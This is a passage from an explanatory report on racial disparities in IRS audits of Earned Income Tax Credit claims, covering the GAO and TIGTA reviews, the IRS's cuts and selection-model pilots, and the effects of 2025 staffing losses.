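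The researchers estimated how much dishonest tax preparers contributed to the disparity, a factor Werfel had raised in his letter without figures. For tax year 2019, preparers whom the IRS was monitoring for high-risk credit claims filed 17 million returns, including 5.8 million that claimed the EITC. These preparers' clients came disproportionately from minority communities. When the researchers excluded all returns from preparers they had identified as unscrupulous, the overall gap in audit rates fell by 21%.

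Dishonest preparers do not necessarily cause a fifth of the disparity. Their clients may differ from other taxpayers in income or family circumstances, and some would have made the same mistakes on their own. Still, the figure suggests that better selection software would leave part of the problem unsolved.

Shaw reported that Hertz also said his team had "basically replicated the headline finding" of the audit study and found it relatively stable over time. Werfel had confirmed much less in his letter to Wyden five weeks earlier. The replication was not fully independent, because Hertz had worked on the original study and his team estimated race by the same method. It was therefore more likely to catch a calculation error than a flaw in the method. The presentation described the work as preliminary and not as IRS policy.

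### Audits that end without proof

IRS officials regard a low no-change rate as a sign of fairness because it suggests that the agency is leaving compliant taxpayers alone. But an audit ends in default when the taxpayer never replies, sends insufficient proof or does not sign the final report. If the IRS closes a default audit before paying the refund, it counts the result as a change, even though some of these taxpayers may have filed correct returns.

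The invented figures below show how this can mislead. They cover 100 audits of each of two types of return. For both types, one in five people who reply in full turns out to have filed correctly.

| Invented data | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 6 | 30 |
| Insufficient reply | 4 | 20 |
| Full reply, return correct | 18 | 10 |
| Full reply, error found | 72 | 40 |
| No-change rate, all audits | 18% | 10% |
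| No-change rate, leaving out nonresponse | 19% | 14% |
| No-change rate, leaving out all default audits | 20% | 20% |

The IRS has confirmed far fewer errors in type B, but the overall rate makes it look like the better target. The division used past results to plan future audits, so it could choose more returns whose filers are unlikely to answer. The scoring model could have had the same problem because it also used past audits to predict which returns would change.

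Default audits are common. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, taxpayers did not respond in 25% to 36% of the audits that came through the Dependent Database. In fiscal year 2023, nonresponse made up about 60% of default audits. If that share was the same in the earlier years, roughly 40% to 60% of the database's audits ended in default.

IRS research found that Black taxpayers were more likely than others not to respond. GAO also cited work by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, on why low-income people may struggle to reply. They move more often, are less likely to have a bank account that could help prove their income and expenses, and are more likely to have trouble reading English. Hertz also said a compliant family might go six to nine months without its refund, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

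In response to GAO's concern, IRS officials conceded that some people who do not reply are probably eligible, but said that past research did not point to a large number. If nearly all people who do not reply had filed incorrect returns, counting their audits as changes would be accurate enough. Officials also said they had estimated that noncompliance rates were overstated to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

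If that estimate is right, default audits do not make Black taxpayers look much less compliant relative to everyone else, and they probably explain little of the disparity. GAO does not give the figures behind the estimate, so it is hard to judge. The estimate also does not measure the harm to individual families. Even if wrongful denials are equally common in audits of Black and non-Black taxpayers, they will affect a larger share of Black taxpayers, because the IRS audits them more often.

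### Six recommendations, all still open

GAO found faults in the selection system that could produce a racial disparity. It did not rerun the selection with each fault corrected, so it could not say how much each one contributed. IRS staff reviewed the Dependent Database every year, but GAO found no comprehensive review of the rules and data, and no guidance on checking them for demographic bias.

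GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. The table gives the IRS's latest updates, from January 2025, as GAO recorded them.

| GAO's recommendation | IRS update, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculate the no-change rate overall, without default audits, and without nonresponse | Would present all three rates in June 2025 |
| Write guidance on using research about equity in the audit workplan | Expected to finish in January 2026 |
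| Review the algorithms' data, assumptions and other components systematically | Had set up a process that could take three to four years from January 2023 to complete |
| Write guidance on checking the Dependent Database for demographic bias | Was drafting it; expected to finish, along with an analysis of selected cases, by September 2025 |
| Judge the system by more than the no-change rate, for example by revenue protected | Already reviewed both measures every year |
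| Assess the reliability of Kidlink and the Federal Case Registry | Expected to finish by July 2025 |

The first of these was already behind schedule. In its April 2024 reply to GAO, the IRS had promised to start using the additional no-change rates that year. On revenue, the two agencies disagreed about both the facts and the remedy. GAO had found that the IRS relied primarily on the no-change rate, while the IRS maintained that it already used both measures.

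In July 2026, GAO still listed all six recommendations as open and showed no IRS update after January 2025. Every completion date that specified a month had passed. The IRS may have done some work that GAO had not yet confirmed. For two recommendations, GAO was waiting for documents to show whether the steps the IRS said it had taken were enough.

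## What the IRS changed and what the results show

### The letter of 18 September 2023

Werfel wrote to Wyden again on 18 September 2023, several months before the filing season he had set as his deadline, and went further than he had in May. He repeated the study's three-to-five ratio and added that "ongoing internal work" at the IRS and the Treasury had "validated" the study's general findings. He still gave no figure from that work, so Wyden could not tell whether he was confirming the ratio or only that a gap existed. Hertz had said in June that his team had "basically replicated the headline finding", which makes it more likely that Werfel was confirming the ratio.

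Werfel said the IRS would substantially reduce correspondence audits of the EITC and several other refundable credits in fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023. The agency had also changed how its automated risk scoring treats information about where children live, and it was piloting two alternative ways of choosing EITC returns. He promised to publish the pilots' results and expected to need several months after the 2024 filing season to judge the effect of the changes.

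According to Werfel's *Prepared Remarks* (2023) to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity, the IRS developed the scoring change between 2020 and 2022, before Elzayn and colleagues released their working paper. Wyden may have hastened the change, but he did not prompt the work behind it. Werfel told Wyden that testing "suggests" the new scoring would make audits more productive and reduce disparities, but he did not give the test results.

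Werfel later briefed the Senate Finance Committee. According to the committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*, Wyden said the commissioner was "on the right track" and welcomed help for lower-income taxpayers "in lieu of poorly targeted audits." He also thanked Werfel for committing to report to Congress every year on progress in eliminating bias from audit selection. The committee still described the problem as "biased audit algorithms," although the largest immediate change was to do fewer EITC audits, which the IRS could have done without changing an algorithm.

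In May 2024 the IRS included racial disparities in audit selection in an annual update. Werfel said the agency had acted "to dramatically reduce the number of those audits" and had changed how it selected them, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*. The story's only audit figures by race came from the 2023 study.

### Fewer EITC audits

The best evidence of what the IRS did is TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). TIGTA reviewed the Taxpayer Services Division, which was called the Wage and Investment Division when GAO examined it.

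| Taxpayer Services Division | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 | −53% |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 | +148% |
| All audits started | 248,133 | 246,628 | −1% |
| Planned staff, EITC audits | 926 | 380 | −59% |
| Planned staff, other audits | 261 | 743 | +185% |

Werfel made the substantial cut in EITC audits that he had promised. But the division started almost as many audits as before, and nearly all of the roughly 251,000 income audits it planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000. These figures therefore do not show a shift to the wealthy. Werfel had presented the cut as part of a turn towards rich individuals, large corporations and complex partnerships. Other IRS divisions mostly handle those audits, and TIGTA's review did not measure whether they had increased.

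The study's lower-bound figures for 2014 give a rough idea of how such a cut could affect the racial disparity. If the IRS halved its EITC audits uniformly and changed nothing else, the overall audit rate would fall from 1.24% to about 0.76% for Black taxpayers and from 0.43% to about 0.34% for others. The gap would shrink by almost half, from 0.81 to about 0.42 percentage points. Black taxpayers would still face about 2.2 times the audit rate of others, and the ratio among EITC claimants would stay at 2.9 because both groups' rates would be halved.

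The actual effect also depends on who received the extra 96,000 or so audits of other kinds. The study found a much smaller racial gap among people who did not claim the EITC, so the shift probably narrowed the overall disparity. It would have narrowed it less if the division's new audits also fell more heavily on Black taxpayers, but TIGTA does not break down either group of audits by race.

The division's plan and the agency-wide plan had matching totals but different numbers for some types of audit, including some EITC audits. The IRS never issued a final version of the agency-wide plan. Anyone comparing disparities by type of audit would first have to find out which plan the agency had followed.

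### The new scoring model and the two pilots

The IRS began using a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024. The model works within the Dependent Database and largely replaced the old scoring model, whose formula GAO had criticised. It changes how the IRS ranks returns for audit, but the agency is still looking for wrongly claimed credits.

In the first pilot, the IRS would test whether a machine-learning model it designed predicts errors in credit eligibility better than the Dependent Database does. These errors include claims for children who do not live with the claimant or lack the required relationship. If the IRS adopted the model, the model would replace the existing rules, filters and checks on residency and relationship. The IRS expected to start the pilot in fiscal year 2025 and have results about a year later.

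A better prediction model could reduce the disparity that comes from prediction errors, but probably not the part that comes from pursuing overclaimed credits.

The second pilot tests a version of the study's main proposal. A machine-learning model picks returns that claim the EITC or another refundable credit and also report a business on Schedule C, the form for sole proprietors. Examiners then check the business expenses by mail. The pilot began in August 2024, and the IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025. Officials told TIGTA that prioritizing larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those eligible for audit.

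This is narrower than the researchers' simulation, which counted all underreported tax. A sole proprietor can mail receipts to support a deduction, but an examiner will have more trouble finding cash sales by letter. The pilot could therefore have disappointing results even if the researchers were right about the value of fuller audits.

The IRS planned to test both models on audits that begin after it has paid the refund. Families would then avoid the months of waiting that make an ordinary EITC audit so hard on them, but a family that failed the audit would have to repay money it might already have spent.

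Working with the Social Security Administration, the IRS also filled in many of the parental Social Security numbers missing from its data, particularly mothers'. Many fathers' numbers were still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers. The IRS was testing whether health-insurance tax forms could fill some of the gaps, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). The advisers called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would reduce the disparity.

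The advisers were more sceptical about tax preparers, whom Werfel had also promised to pursue. According to IRS figures, Black taxpayers made up 20% of all EITC claimants and 26% of those who used a high-risk preparer. Hispanic taxpayers made up 25% and 39% of these groups. The advisers said they could not verify from these numbers that preparers had contributed to Black taxpayers' higher audit rate. Preparers may still explain part of it, as Hertz's team had estimated. If they were the main cause, Hispanic taxpayers should have the highest audit rates, but the advisers noted that Black taxpayers do.

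### No target for reducing the disparity

TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for not setting a measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The agency planned to wait until most audits had closed, estimate the race of the people it had audited, and then adjust its selection, but it had not decided how to use the estimates. Managers said they would compare future results with the disparities found in the Stanford study and in the agency's own research, which provides a baseline but not a target.

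Officials also said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, regardless of race. Hertz's team had used much the same test for algorithmic bias, and the IRS could pass it even if audit rates still differed by race. In the study's data, Black EITC claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent about 1.6 times as often as others. If the IRS reduced the ratio of audit rates from 2.9 to 1.6, officials could reasonably say that audits matched noncompliance, at least for that error. TIGTA added that it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race.

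By the time of the review, the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities under the new scoring model, but it told TIGTA that reporting the findings would be premature until most of the audits had closed.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS define measures of success and monitor them. The IRS agreed and promised "a standard annual process for monitoring the demographics of audit selection" that would be consistent with law and regulation. An annual estimate would be an improvement, but the IRS did not commit in that response to reducing the disparity by any amount or to publishing the estimates.

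### Improper payments and the cost of the remedy

The usual objection to auditing fewer EITC returns is that a large share of the credit is paid improperly. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the EITC's improper payment rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate for all refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. Some of these payments result from fraud, but the Bipartisan Policy Center notes that many come from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

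The latest rise in the improper payment rate followed the cut in EITC audits, but the cut is too small to explain much of it. The IRS started about 97,000 fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024. If each would have stopped an error of $9,595, the average in the study's best-case selection for overclaimed credits, the total would be about $0.9 billion. Improper payments of $28.1 billion at a rate of 26.5% imply total credits of about $106 billion, so those audits would account for less than one of the 4.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out people who may overclaim because they expect fewer audits, though few taxpayers are likely to know how many the IRS conducts.

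The same arithmetic suggests that audits would not have lowered the rate much. Treasury officials have said it will not fall below 10% unless the credits are significantly restructured, including through legislation, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Niskanen Center's *Balancing program integrity and administrative burdens* recommends verifying eligibility before payment instead, but an earlier attempt at reform failed over a Republican proposal for EITC "precertification". Checks before payment could also deny credits to eligible families if the IRS relied on the same incomplete records about children.

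Pressure over improper payments has shaped audit selection. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity found that reports on the subject led TIGTA, GAO and Congress to push the IRS towards more EITC audits. TIGTA and GAO have since criticised how the IRS handles the resulting racial disparity. The IRS needs someone to decide how much weight to give each complaint, and Congress has not done so.

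The other serious objection is cost. The study puts the cost of an EITC audit at $370 when the return has substantial business income and $23 otherwise. These figures can support either side, depending on whether the budget is fixed. With perfect knowledge, selecting by total underreported tax finds an average error of $22,578. Dividing the errors by the costs gives about $61 per dollar spent on a business-income audit and about $417 per dollar spent on an ordinary EITC audit. These ratios are only illustrative because they combine ideal selection with average costs, but they explain why an agency short of money would choose the cheap audits.

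Replacing one ordinary audit with one business-income audit costs $347 more and finds nearly $13,000 more in underreported tax. Even if real examiners found only a tenth of that, the extra tax would be more than three times the extra cost. The researchers' conclusion that such audits would raise more revenue is therefore strongest if Congress pays for the extra work. This supports Wyden's argument about budgets more than his argument about algorithms. The calculation omits what audits cost the taxpayers being audited.

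### The IRS after Werfel

Wyden lost the chair of the Senate Finance Committee in January 2025, and Werfel left the IRS the same month. Six people led the agency between 21 January and August, according to a list from the committee. The last, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, became acting commissioner, and Frank Bisignano later became the agency's chief executive. Werfel, who had made the original commitments, was therefore no longer commissioner when IRS officials promised annual monitoring in their response to TIGTA in May 2025.

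The IRS also shrank from about 102,000 employees to 74,000 during 2025, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. The Taxpayer Services Division lost 21% of its staff. Bisignano has insisted that the agency had enough people. Williamson and Chen (2026) dispute this in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, arguing that its capacity to serve taxpayers and enforce the law has declined. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

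On 26 January 2026, Wyden and nine other senators wrote to Bessent that these losses would shift audits from the rich to working people. They said the IRS had lost 26% of the revenue agents who audit large businesses and wealthy taxpayers (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Nearly all the people overseeing its new unit for large partnerships had quit. Werfel's plan to focus audits on the wealthy had depended on such specialists.

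The senators also noted that the IRS audited 0.7% of EITC returns, compared with 0.6% of returns from people earning $500,000 to $1 million. They chose a favourable comparison, which left out people with higher incomes. The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that the audit rate for tax year 2021 was 3.9% for people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million and 6.6% for those with $10 million or more. The 0.02% audit rate for partnerships is better evidence for Wyden's case, because wealthy people can earn much of their income through them.

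His prediction concerns the mix of audits, but the total number has also changed. The IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 the year before, according to Money (2026), which cites the Taxpayer Advocate Service. TIGTA counted more than 205,000 audits started in 2024 by the Taxpayer Services Division alone. If the two counts are comparable, the division opened at least 41,000 fewer audits in 2025, which means that many low- and middle-income people avoided an audit because of the cuts. Black taxpayers could still make up a larger share of those still audited.

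Race had become a small part of Wyden's inquiry by 2026, when only one of the ten questions in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Leads Democrats Warning that Trump IRS Cuts Will Overburden Working Class* (2026) mentioned it. In that question, the sixth, the senators asked what the IRS had done in 2025 about racial disparities in audit selection and what it planned next. They requested answers by 16 February, but no reply appears to be public. They cited Werfel's September 2023 letter for the three-to-five ratio, which suggests that they had received no newer estimate in the annual reports he had promised.

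Much of the letter was about artificial intelligence. Bessent had said that "smarter IT" and "this AI boom" could make up for lost auditors, and Wyden wanted evidence. He also asked what would stop the IRS from shifting towards easy audits by mail. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, but had no plan to replace the skills it was losing.

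The research unit that estimates taxpayers' race for the IRS lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. GAO does not say whether any of them worked on audit disparities. Officials warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training selection models. One said the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because it might lack the staff to do the audits. GAO does not identify the model, so it may be unrelated to the EITC pilots.

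The IRS tightened one safeguard. Its February 2026 policy treats AI that influences who gets audited as "high-impact", Money reported. Under the policy, a team of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers must check that the people responsible for such a system have followed the required risk management practices. This could help catch a biased model before the IRS uses it, if the agency has enough people to do the checks. By February 2026, the team that oversees AI across the IRS had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

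Under the IRS's timetable, results from both pilots were due by the autumn of 2026. The agency does not appear to have published any of them, or any estimate of audit rates by race since it introduced the new scoring model.
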